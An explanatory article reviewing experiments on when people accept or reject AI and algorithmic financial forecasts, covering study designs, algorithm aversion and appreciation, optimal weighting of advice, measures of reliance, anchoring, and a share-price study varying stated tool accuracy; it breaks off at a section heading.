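# When people accept or reject an AI tool's financial forecast: what the experiments show and how to judge them

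## What the experiments ask people to do

Computer models forecast share prices, loan defaults and investment returns, and often a person sees the forecast and then makes the decision. For about two decades, psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether people follow these forecasts, how closely, and whether they would have done better to follow them more or less.

In a typical trial, a participant sees a line chart of a company's closing share price over twelve months, with no company name or dates and a starting price of 100. The participant forecasts the price 30 days after the line ends, say 112. After nine more charts, the first one returns with a computer model's forecast beside it, say 104. The participant then enters a final forecast, and is free to keep 112, switch to 104 or choose any other number. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse,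 Hanaki and Mao, 2024) reports trials of this kind, run online with 288 students at Osaka University. The charts showed real companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, so the researchers already knew the price that followed and could pay the students for accuracy.

The 104 is an AI forecast, a prediction that a computer model produces and shows to a person who makes the final decision. Older papers use the terms "algorithm" or "statistical model", sometimes for nothing more than an average.

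A participant who submits 104 accepts the forecast. Acceptance means adopting the tool's figure, or picking the option that follows it, in a single decision. Reliance is how far someone's final answers depend on the tool's forecasts over the whole run of decisions. A student who moves from 112 to 108, and makes similar adjustments on chart after chart, never accepts a forecast outright but still relies on the tool a good deal.

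Trust is the confidence in the tool that people report on a questionnaire. It can differ from how they behave. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people staked a bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster and rated their confidence in each. Most of those who rated the two equally had staked their bonus on the human, so a trust score is weak evidence about reliance.

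Over-reliance means following the tool more than would give the best expected result, given what the person knew at the time, and under-reliance means following it less. One bad outcome doesn't show either, because following a good tool can still be a good decision when its forecast turns out wrong. Stated accuracy is the figure users are given for how often or how closely the tool has been right, such as "correct 80% of the time" or "off by 5% on average".

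### Three designs and what they leave out

Psychologists call the share-chart design a judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. Most research on how people take advice from algorithms uses this design, according to *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026). Researchers use it because the first forecast records what the person would have done alone, so they can measure how much the person changes it after seeing the advice.

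In the usual version, participants don't decide whether to seek advice. They receive the tool's forecast free and without asking for it, whereas investors often have to pay for advice and so must first decide what it is worth. Hanaki and colleagues set out to fill this gap. Participants also don't buy the share or choose how much to put at risk. And when a participant leaves their forecast unchanged, the data don't show whether they doubt the tool or are very sure of their own reading of the chart.

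In another design, participants choose between gambles for money instead of judging forecasts, and one of the gambles is described as "following an AI". For example, they might choose between a sure 50 dollars and following an AI that is correct 80% of the time, which pays 100 dollars if the AI is right. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono used gambles described this way to estimate how much weight people give to a stated accuracy. The researcher sets the odds exactly, and a series of such choices can show how much an "80%" counts in a decision compared with a "60%". However, participants have no chart to read or opinion of their own to defend, and the "AI" can be just a label on a lottery.

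The cheapest method is a written scenario, in which people read about a situation and say what they would do or how they would feel. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) uses scenarios to study a topic some way from share prices, whether people will forgo a guaranteed reward when they believe their choice has already been predicted. Each scenario came in three versions, with no prediction, a human expert's prediction or an AI's. More people gave up the reward in the AI version than in the version with no prediction, but the odds of giving it up were 1.67 times as high with the human expert as with the AI. Without the human-expert version, readers might have credited the whole effect to AI.

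Scenarios can cover situations that no laboratory could stage, such as a pension decision involving a lifetime's savings. But participants only imagine the situation, so their answers are guesses about what they would do, usually with nothing at stake.

### Assignment, comparison and pay

All three designs depend on random assignment. Chance decides who sees which version, so the groups differ on average only in the thing under study. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) give a clear example in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged other people's guesses. Since the advice was identical and the groups were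 random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from how the source was described.

That is a comparison between participants, in which each person sees one version. In a comparison within participants, each person sees several versions and their responses are compared with one another, which removes the noise from some people being more suggestible than others. The drawback is that an earlier task can affect responses to a later one, and people who see more than one version may guess what the researcher is testing. Randomising the order helps with the first problem but doesn't stop people from guessing.

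Tse and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. Groups of students heard different things about the tool's accuracy and had different amounts of practice. Every student also did two tasks in random order, one allowing any final figure and one forcing a choice between the student's own forecast and the tool's. The two tasks used different charts as well as different rules, so a difference in results could not be attributed to the rules alone. The researchers therefore analysed the tasks separately and did not compare them.

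A task is incentivised when pay depends on the participant's decisions. In the share trials, an exact final forecast earned 200 points, worth 6 yen each. Each percentage point of error reduced that by 10 points, so a forecast 5% off earned 150 and one more than 20% off earned nothing. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen chart out of twenty, which gave students a reason to take every chart seriously.

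Paying people for accuracy means careless answers cost them money, but the details of the payment rule can change the result. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people a bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others received steadily less as their average error grew. The people offered the bonus were less willing to bet on the model. The generous target seems to have made them more confident in their own forecasts, but confidence in the model did not differ between the groups.

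### Where the question came from

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges and found that the formulas did better overall. Practitioners were sceptical, and people told stories about their resistance for decades before anyone tested it properly.

In an early test, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, asked participants to forecast share prices and then adjust their forecasts after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but one group believed it came from a human expert and the other believed it came from a statistical method. The advice improved accuracy in both groups, but people discounted it much more heavily when they thought it was statistical. In a second study, each participant had two advisers. Two statistical sources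 had as much influence as two human experts, but participants who had one of each paid far more attention to the expert.

Dietvorst and colleagues named this reluctance algorithm aversion, a term that now commonly means relying less on an algorithm than on a person or oneself when the algorithm is at least as good. Their own claim was narrower and concerned what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people, randomly assigned to four groups, played admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done. One group saw a model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own for ten paid forecasts, worth up to a dollar each.

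People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it. This also happened when the human alternative was another participant, and when the task was ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model was more accurate every time, with human forecasters' average errors 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. In one of the four studies that varied what people saw, the effect among those who had seen the model do better was small enough to be chance. Confidence in the model fell after people saw its errors in all four of those studies, while confidence in the human, who made bigger errors, fell in only one.

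High initial expectations may be part of the trouble, because almost any real record would fall short of them. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6.

Four years later Logg and colleagues reported what looks like the reverse. In the photograph experiment, people moved their first guess an average of 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. They also asked 119 researchers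 to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers predicted aversion.

The appreciation and aversion findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Participants in the appreciation experiments had seen no errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion experiments who had seen no errors either preferred the model or split about evenly. They also note that later papers often cite the 2015 work as evidence of a general distaste for algorithms. That work showed that preference for the model started fairly high and fell after people saw it make errors.

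People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any track record and varied only that alternative. When participants chose between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when they chose between the algorithm and themselves. So some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion, and an experiment that only offers a choice between the tool and oneself cannot separate the two.

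The 2009 result is harder to explain. Those participants also had no track record to go on, yet they discounted the statistical source. However, their human adviser was an expert, whereas the people in the photograph experiment were ordinary participants in an earlier study. Preferring an expert is not clearly a mistake because, as Logg and colleagues observe, there is no standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. The expert label is the most likely explanation for the difference. But the two papers also covered different subject matter, and people had another decade to become familiar with computers. Neither paper's results can rule out those explanations.

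### Why finance, and why finance is awkward

Financial forecasts are easier to study in these experiments than forecasts of, say, romantic attraction, because researchers can check them against actual market prices. With an old price series, a researcher can score a 30-day forecast as soon as a participant enters it. People also understand that a bad forecast costs money, and researchers can reproduce that on a small scale by paying participants according to their accuracy.

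Share prices are an awkward choice for a forecasting task because they are close to unpredictable. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information. If so, a chart of the past year is almost no help in predicting the next month. Hanaki and colleagues, whose participants bid for forecasts, point out that anyone who believes the hypothesis should pay nothing for them, whoever the forecaster is. Many people don't believe it. In earlier experiments that they cite, many participants thought they could predict a price series, or at least its direction, even after the experimenters had told them it was a random walk, a series whose next step does not depend on its earlier ones.

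This makes stated accuracy hard to manipulate in an experiment. An average percentage error can sound more impressive than it is, because many shares move only modestly in 30 days and a rule that always forecasts "no change" would often be fairly close. An informed participant should not believe a claim that a tool correctly predicts the direction of a share price nine times in ten. Someone who ignores such a tool may dislike taking advice from a machine or may know something about markets, and researchers can't tell which from the final forecast.

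## Working out when accepting is right, and measuring acceptance

To judge whether someone trusted an AI forecast too much or too little, we need to know what the best response would have been. This is easiest to work out when the forecast has only two possible answers. Suppose a tool forecasts whether a share will rise or fall over the next month, and 80% of its forecasts are right. A participant studies the chart and expects a rise, but the tool forecasts a fall.

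A participant should accept the tool's forecast if the tool's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer on that chart. This rule assumes that rises and falls are equally likely beforehand, that the tool is equally good at forecasting both, and that its errors are independent of the participant's. For example, suppose a tool that is 80% accurate forecasts a fall, but the participant is 55% sure of a rise. The participant gives a fall a 45% chance, and the tool forecasts 80% of falls correctly, so the probability that it forecasts a fall and is right is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. The tool also wrongly forecasts a fall before 20% of rises, so the probability that it forecasts a fall and is wrong is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. Given the tool's forecast, the probability of a fall is therefore 0.36 / 0.47, or 77%, and the participant should switch. For someone who is 90% sure of a rise, the same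 calculation gives 0.08 for a fall and 0.18 for a rise, so they should keep their own answer.

In a market that rises in 80% of months, a tool that always forecasts a rise is right 80% of the time, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows how often the market rises. If the tool and the participant both extend recent trends, they will tend to go wrong on the same charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

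An accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that people should accept 80% of the forecasts. Suppose a user is right 55% of the time alone. They would score 80% by accepting every forecast, but only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 75% by accepting a random 80% of them and giving their own answer on the rest. Each forecast they reject at random replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 55% chance.

Rejecting forecasts helps only if the user can tell which ones to reject. If the same user could recognise a tenth of the charts on which they were right 95% of the time, and the tool were still right on 80% of those, they would be right on 81.5% of all charts by using their own answers for that tenth and the tool's for the rest.

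Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, do a similar calculation for a tool that is right 70% of the time. A person who accepts a random 70% of its recommendations scores only 58%. The loss is larger than in the example above because rejecting a recommendation here means submitting the opposite answer, whereas the user above gives their own answer, which often matches the tool's. Depending on which recommendations the person accepts, the same 70% acceptance rate can produce any score from 40% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating acceptance above the tool's accuracy as over-reliance. Expected results are a better standard, because under that definition someone who accepts everything from an 80%-accurate tool over-relies on it, even if they can't tell its good forecasts from its bad ones and no other policy would earn them more.

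A very bad two-way forecast can also be useful. If a tool is reliably right only 20% of the time, a user who always does the opposite is right 80% of the time. A tool that is right half the time is useless. Reversing the forecasts works only if the tool's record is trustworthy and there are exactly two outcomes, since knowing that a price forecast of 104 is wrong doesn't reveal the right price. It also complicates measurement, because a user who reverses every forecast depends on the tool completely but never accepts its forecasts.

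Many studies use a different standard, under which people rely on a tool appropriately if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this standard leads to contradictions. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which the standard counts as over-reliance. For example, over 100 charts, the user who scores 75% accepts 80 forecasts, of which 16 are wrong, and makes 9 mistakes of their own on the other 20. Accepting the tool's forecasts accounts for 16 of their 25 mistakes, but they would make fewer mistakes overall if they accepted more of them.

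### The best weight for a numerical forecast

A participant can also move a price forecast part of the way toward the tool's. Let w be the weight on the tool's forecast, so that the final forecast is (1 − w) times the participant's first forecast plus w times the tool's. The weight is 0 if the participant keeps the first forecast and 1 if they adopt the tool's.

Write h for the person's typical error and a for the tool's. "Typical" here means the root mean square, which comes from squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. Write r for the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 when they are unrelated and close to 1 when the person and the tool tend to miss in the same direction on the same charts. The average squared error of the final forecast is then

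(1 − w)²·h² + w²·a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·h·a

The last term is the part of the error that the two forecasts share, which mixing them can't remove. To find the weight with the smallest average squared error, set the derivative with respect to w to zero and solve:

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces this result to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. The derivation assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average, and that the sizes of their errors are stable over time. It also assumes squared-error loss, under which missing by 10 is four times as bad as missing by 5. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of forecasts, with the added condition that the weights sum to one.

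Suppose the participant's typical error is 8% of the price. The table shows the best weight to give a good tool and a poor one, and the typical error under different policies.

| Tool's typical error | Correlation (r) | Best weight on the tool | Error at the best weight | Error from a simple average | Error from adopting the tool's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0 | 0.73 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
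| 4.9% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 4.9% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 18.4% | 0 | 0.16 | 7.3% | 10.0% | 18.4% |
| 18.4% | 0.5 | about 0 | 8.0% | 11.7% | 18.4% |

Suppose a participant first forecasts 112 and then sees 104 from the good tool. If their errors are unrelated, the best final forecast is about 106. The participant's own forecast is the less accurate of the two but should still get some weight, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cancel less, and the best final forecast is just under 105. The poor tool should get a little weight when its errors are unrelated to the participant's. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives it a weight of −0.04, which in practice means ignoring it.

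Correlated errors are likely in share-price tasks because the person and the tool see the same price history, and news that arrives after both have made their forecasts pushes both errors in the same direction. The best weight on the good tool is 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.6, and the best weight on the poor tool is zero once it reaches about 0.43. When two forecasters differ this much in skill, picking the better one can be close to the best policy.

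A deviation from the best weight may also have little effect on accuracy or pay. In the second row of the table, full adoption is so close to the best weight that the errors match after rounding. So it makes sense to judge participants by how much accuracy or pay they lost, as well as by how far their weight was from the best one.

When the person and the tool are equally accurate, the formula gives a best weight of exactly 0.5, whatever the correlation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a weight of 50% as generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent. That is reasonable if nothing suggests that either side is better. But when the tool is known to be poor, averaging with it gives an error of 10% in the table, compared with 8% for ignoring it.

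Real participants don't know h or r, and even professional forecasters struggle to estimate them, so it is unsurprising when a participant can't produce the figure 0.73. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that weights estimated from a limited record often do worse than a simple average because the estimates are uncertain. High correlation makes them even less reliable. *Forecast combinations* also describes the simple average as hard to beat.

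The assumption that the penalty grows with the square of the miss matters less if errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, because the weight that gives the narrowest curve is then best under any rule that pays less for larger misses. That includes Tse and colleagues' payment rule, which took off points in proportion to the size of the miss and stopped at a 20% error.

### What each measure of acceptance records

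In an up-or-down task, researchers can count how often people's final answers match the tool's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, show why this agreement rate can mislead. They asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted each student's outcome and was correct for 11 of them. Of the 298 people in the analysis, 146 had to answer before seeing the prediction.

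The rate at which people's final answers match the AI's can overstate their reliance on it, because it includes cases in which they would have given the same answer anyway. Across all participants, final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time, but people in the group of 146 switched only 35% of the time when the AI contradicted their first answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reliance only over cases where the person and the AI disagree.

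To measure how often people switch to the AI's answer, a study must first ask for their own, and asking can change what they do. Spillner and colleagues found that committing to an answer first made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, although earlier work had suggested the opposite. A switch rate from such a study may therefore not apply to a product that shows its forecast straight away.

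For numerical forecasts the usual measure is the shift rate, which most papers call the "weight of advice":

shift rate = (final forecast − first forecast) / (tool's forecast − first forecast)

A participant who goes from 112 to 108 after seeing the tool's forecast of 104 has a shift rate of (108 − 112) / (104 − 112) = 0.5. The shift rate is the observed counterpart of w, so researchers can compare it directly with the best weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses the same ratio, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to read it as a belief about quality. If errors are independent and people weigh each forecast by how precise they think it is, the shift rate divided by one minus the shift rate equals the tool's perceived precision relative to their own, where precision is one divided by the squared typical error. A shift rate of 0.5 means they treat the tool as equally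 precise, and 0.75 means they treat it as three times as precise.

The shift rate is unreliable when the participant's first forecast is close to the tool's. If the first forecast is 112 and the tool's is 111, a participant who looks at the chart again and settles on 109 has a shift rate of 3, and one who settles on 113 has a shift rate of −1. Both may have changed their forecasts for reasons unrelated to the tool. If the tool also forecasts 112, the formula divides by zero.

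Researchers often set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did so in a task where people worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a savings goal, then saw the average of 20 answers from a GPT model. Capping the values this way stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also counts the participant who moved from 112 to 109 as having fully adopted the tool's forecast. Researchers can instead leave out charts on which the person's initial forecast was very close to the tool's, or estimate the weights with a regression across many charts. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, regression is generally preferable but harder to interpret when the person and the tool draw on the same information.

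An average shift rate can also hide differences between individuals. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway, but also if half the people ignore the tool and the other half adopt its forecast outright. With the good tool in the table, and if its errors are unrelated to people's own, the typical error would be 4.7% in the first group and 6.6% in the second. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports a typical average of 0.3 across studies of this kind and repeats a warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick that such averages may hide a mixture of strategies. A study should therefore report how many responses fell at 0, at 1 and in between.

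Some studies measure only how close the final forecast is to the tool's. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer may be close to the model's because the person moved towards it or because they already held a similar view. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, used closeness in a study where 218 people rated job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores. Some of the scores were 40% too low, and people who saw explanations for those scores stayed closer to them. The comparison shows that the explanations changed ratings on average, but closeness alone can't show whether any one person followed the algorithm or reached a similar view from the applicant's CV.

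Willingness to pay, which Hanaki and colleagues measured through bids, shows what people think a forecast is worth before they see it. Their bids can be compared with the extra money the forecast can be expected to earn. Under Tse and colleagues' payment rule of 60 yen per percentage point of error, a forecast that cut someone's average error from 8% to 4.2% would be worth roughly 230 yen on a chart that counted for pay. A low bid may reflect doubts about the tool, overconfidence or unfamiliarity with bidding, and someone who bids high may still use the forecast poorly.

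For gambles, researchers can look for the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. In the earlier example, following the AI gives an 80% chance of 100 dollars. If a participant prefers this to a sure 60 dollars but would rather have a sure 70, their certainty equivalent is between 60 and 70. The gamble pays 80 on average, but a lower certainty equivalent doesn't prove that the participant distrusts the AI, because a person who dislikes risk would also accept less than 80 for a lottery without an AI.

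Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the furthest from behaviour. Spillner and colleagues' participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the 15 decisions. Their scores correlated at only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. People who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but didn't rely on it more. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The weak correlation supports this argument, though it comes from a hypothetical task that paid participants a flat fee.

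Researchers don't yet know how well these measures agree. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that this is unclear even for human advice, and that the uncertainty makes it hard to combine results across studies. Two studies may both report "more trust in AI" when one measured a questionnaire score and the other a shift rate, and there is no reliable way to convert between them.

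### How much people rely, and on which forecasts

Two changes to a tool can raise people's accuracy by the same amount even if one makes them accept fewer recommendations and the other makes them accept more. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a tool that is right 70% of the time. At first, people accept half its recommendations at random and score 50%. One type of explanation lowers acceptance to 30%, but everything people accept is correct, and they score 60%. Another type raises acceptance to 90%, and people also score 60%, even though the only recommendations they reject are correct. Reporting only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good, although the first helped people spot the tool's mistakes and the second made them accept almost everything.

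Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these effects in real data. They start with what a person could earn by always following the AI or always following their own judgement, whichever is better. They then estimate what an ideal decision-maker would earn by picking the better answer in each case, and what that decision-maker would earn if limited to following the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between these two estimates is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, which they call reliance loss. The difference between the second estimate and the participants' actual earnings is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

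They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law-school entrance exam with an AI's help and suspected that explanations led them to over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so telling those participants to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem.

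The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Because almost every question was unique, Guo and colleagues had to approximate the ideal decision-maker. Their main method lets this decision-maker fit the experiment's results after the fact, which sets a very high standard and can exaggerate how badly people chose. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method.

They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from adding their answers to the AI's. Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a better tool, but it gives them little chance to improve on it. A share-price study with a very accurate tool would have the same limitation.

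### What participants need to know before anyone can call them biased

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call participants' behaviour biased, whether as over-reliance or under-reliance, only if the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best answer. Participants needn't be able to do the calculation themselves, but a perfectly rational person given the same instructions and screen must be able to.

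Participants need to know how their decisions will be scored, because the best decision is the one with the best expected score. They also need information about how the forecasts relate to the outcomes, such as the tool's accuracy or a set of past cases.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions against this standard. It applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and 3 of those did not do so in every version. In 7 of the 39, researchers judged responses by the same rule they used to pay participants. Another 14 paid a flat reward, so participants had to guess what counted as doing well. The sample came from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021, and economics experiments may do better, at least on payment.

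When participants do have the information, researchers can ask where those participants went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible losses: people may start with the wrong background beliefs, misread the screen, update their beliefs poorly, or choose badly given their updated beliefs. Misunderstanding the task can cause any of these.

The share-chart task shows how hard the standard is to meet. Participants may know the payment rule and the tool's average error, but the best weight also depends on their own average error and on the correlation between their errors and the tool's. Someone who has never seen how their own forecasts turned out must guess both. Suppose a participant believes their typical error is 4% when it is really 8%. Under that belief, the best weight on the 4.9% tool is 0.40 if the errors are unrelated. A participant who moves 40% of the way is using the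 advice correctly and is wrong only about their own skill, which they had no way to check during the experiment.

People use their own knowledge in real decisions, so researchers might think participants should be free to use it in the laboratory too. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a study also tests whether participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. They recommend collecting people's own predictions first and treating them as part of the problem, as Guo and colleagues do. The researcher can then estimate h and r, but participants still aren't given that estimate.

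Studies that fall short of the standard can still be useful. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a label or an explanation changed what people did, or even made them more accurate. Comparing groups can sometimes reveal a mistake too. Suppose one group hears that the tool's typical error is 4.9%, a similar group hears 18.4%, and everyone in both moves halfway from their own forecast to the tool's on every chart. Moving halfway is right only for people who are exactly as accurate as the tool, and similar people can't match both a tool with a 4.9% error and one with an 18.4% error. So if both groups believed the figures, at least one gave the tool the wrong weight, even though nobody knows the best weight for either.

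### Is moving towards the tool's forecast "anchoring"?

Some researchers describe the influence of an AI recommendation as anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the classic demonstration. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, so any influence it had on the guesses was an error.

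An AI forecast usually carries information, so people who use it should end up closer to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures anchoring with the shift rate. By that measure, a participant who moves 73% of the way towards the good tool's forecast is strongly anchored, even when moving 73% of the way is the best possible response.

Collins tests the anchoring claim on two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. In the main task of the first experiment, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had deliberately reversed eight of its 36 predictions. In the second experiment, it was right about 60% of the time.

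In the second experiment, people working alone did better than people with AI help on the cases where the AI was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this harm to anchoring. Collins objects that the workers could only have avoided it by ignoring the AI, and that they had every reason to believe the 85%. By the rule for two-way forecasts, a worker who believed it should have accepted the recommendation unless they were more than 85% sure of their own answer. The workers with AI help did much better than the others when the AI was right, and overall the groups scored about the same. Accepting was also right by Hullman and colleagues' standard, because the information the workers received pointed to the wrong answer.

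The evidence that best fits anchoring comes from the first experiment, where workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Those with the most time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, as we would expect if people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. But the result was barely significant, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Collins adds that we can't tell from disagreement whether someone is adjusting away from an anchor or sensibly deferring to the AI until they spot a clear reason not to.

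Another approach is to vary when people see the AI's recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues had people estimate a defendant's risk of re-arrest, showing them the recommendation either from the start or only after they had made their own prediction. They found no clear difference in accuracy. This is only weak evidence against anchoring, because people could move closer to the AI's answers without becoming more or less accurate. Guo and colleagues found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean similar use of the AI.

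People can also stick too closely to their own first forecast. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 participants gave advice less weight than was optimal under a Bayesian model. They gave it less than half the weight even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. Collins thinks this is the more common problem and cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But this can also happen because people follow the AI on the wrong cases, as in the law-exam experiment, so we can't tell from the review whether they give it too little weight.

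A share-price study could separate anchoring from the use of advice by showing everyone the same number. The researchers would tell one group that the number was drawn at random and the other that it was the forecast of a tool with a known record. Any movement towards the number in the first group would be anchoring. If the second group moved further, the extra movement would be the effect of believing the number was informative, and the researchers could then ask whether that belief had moved people too far.

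## Telling people how accurate the tool is

How much weight a person should give a tool's forecast depends on their own error as well as the tool's. The tool's makers can state its error in a sentence, but people rarely know their own. *When Life Gives You AI* (Biermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier research, people used information about accuracy to adjust their reliance, though imperfectly. The share-price experiment by Tse and colleagues helps explain why, because the researchers varied what students knew about the tool and about themselves.

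### A good tool and a poor one

Tse and colleagues ran the experiment online in the first week of December 2020. They asked the 288 students to act as financial advisers whose company had built a forecasting algorithm. The instructions stated the algorithm's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is its average miss as a percentage of the actual price. The stated error was about 4.9% for 146 students and about 18.4% for the other 142. Both figures came from a large set of test charts. The researchers had designed the more accurate algorithm to forecast better than people and the other to forecast worse.

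Some students went straight to the main tasks. Others first practised on ten separate charts, then saw the price that followed each chart, how far off each of their forecasts was, and their average error. The rest practised the same way but also saw the tool's forecasts and errors on those ten charts. With two tools and three practice conditions, there were six groups of 45 to 50 students.

The two main tasks covered ten charts each, and students received no feedback during either. In the picking task, students had to choose between their own forecast and the tool's, and the average shift rate is the share of charts on which they chose the tool's. In the free task, they could enter any number, and the rate is how far they moved from their own forecast toward the tool's, as an average share of the distance between the two.

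| What students had seen | Picking, good tool (4.9%) | Picking, poor tool (18.4%) | Free, good tool (4.9%) | Free, poor tool (18.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.624 | 0.476 | 0.515 | 0.469 |
| Practice, own results | 0.481 | 0.198 | 0.435 | 0.171 |
| Practice, own and tool's results | 0.552 | 0.277 | 0.482 | 0.168 |
| Best rate for someone with an 8% error | 1 | 0 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.16 |

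The bottom row applies the weighting formula to the stated errors. In the free task, the best rate depends on whether the student's errors are unrelated to the tool's or have a correlation of 0.5 with them. In the picking task, a student who can't tell a tool's good forecasts from its bad ones should always choose the good tool's forecast and never the poor tool's.

In the free task, students without practice moved about halfway towards the tool's forecast, whichever of the two tools they had. That is a shift rate of about 0.5, higher than the typical rate of about 0.3, even though students with the poor tool knew that it missed by 18.4% on average.

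The stated accuracy made more difference in the picking task, where students chose the good tool's forecast on 62% of charts and the poor tool's on 48%, a statistically significant gap. Even so, choosing the poor tool's forecast on nearly half the charts raised the students' average error from 8.2% to 10.3%. Under the payment rule, an increase of that size costs a student up to about 127 yen on a chart that counts for pay, where a perfect forecast earns 1,200 yen.

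These students had nothing to compare the 18.4% with. After each task they rated their own accuracy against the tool's, on a scale from −5 (much less accurate) to 5 (much more accurate). The average ratings were slightly negative with both tools, at −1.0 and −0.4 in the two tasks with the good tool and −0.7 and −0.5 with the poor one. On average, students with the poor tool thought it was a little more accurate than they were, even though their own errors were less than half the size of its stated error.

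The students may have taken the tool's error figure as a sign of how hard the task was. Someone who hears that a company's algorithm misses by 18.4% could reasonably conclude that share prices are very hard to forecast and that their own forecasts must miss by at least as much. The ratings fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they don't measure how large students expected their own errors to be.

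### What changed after practice

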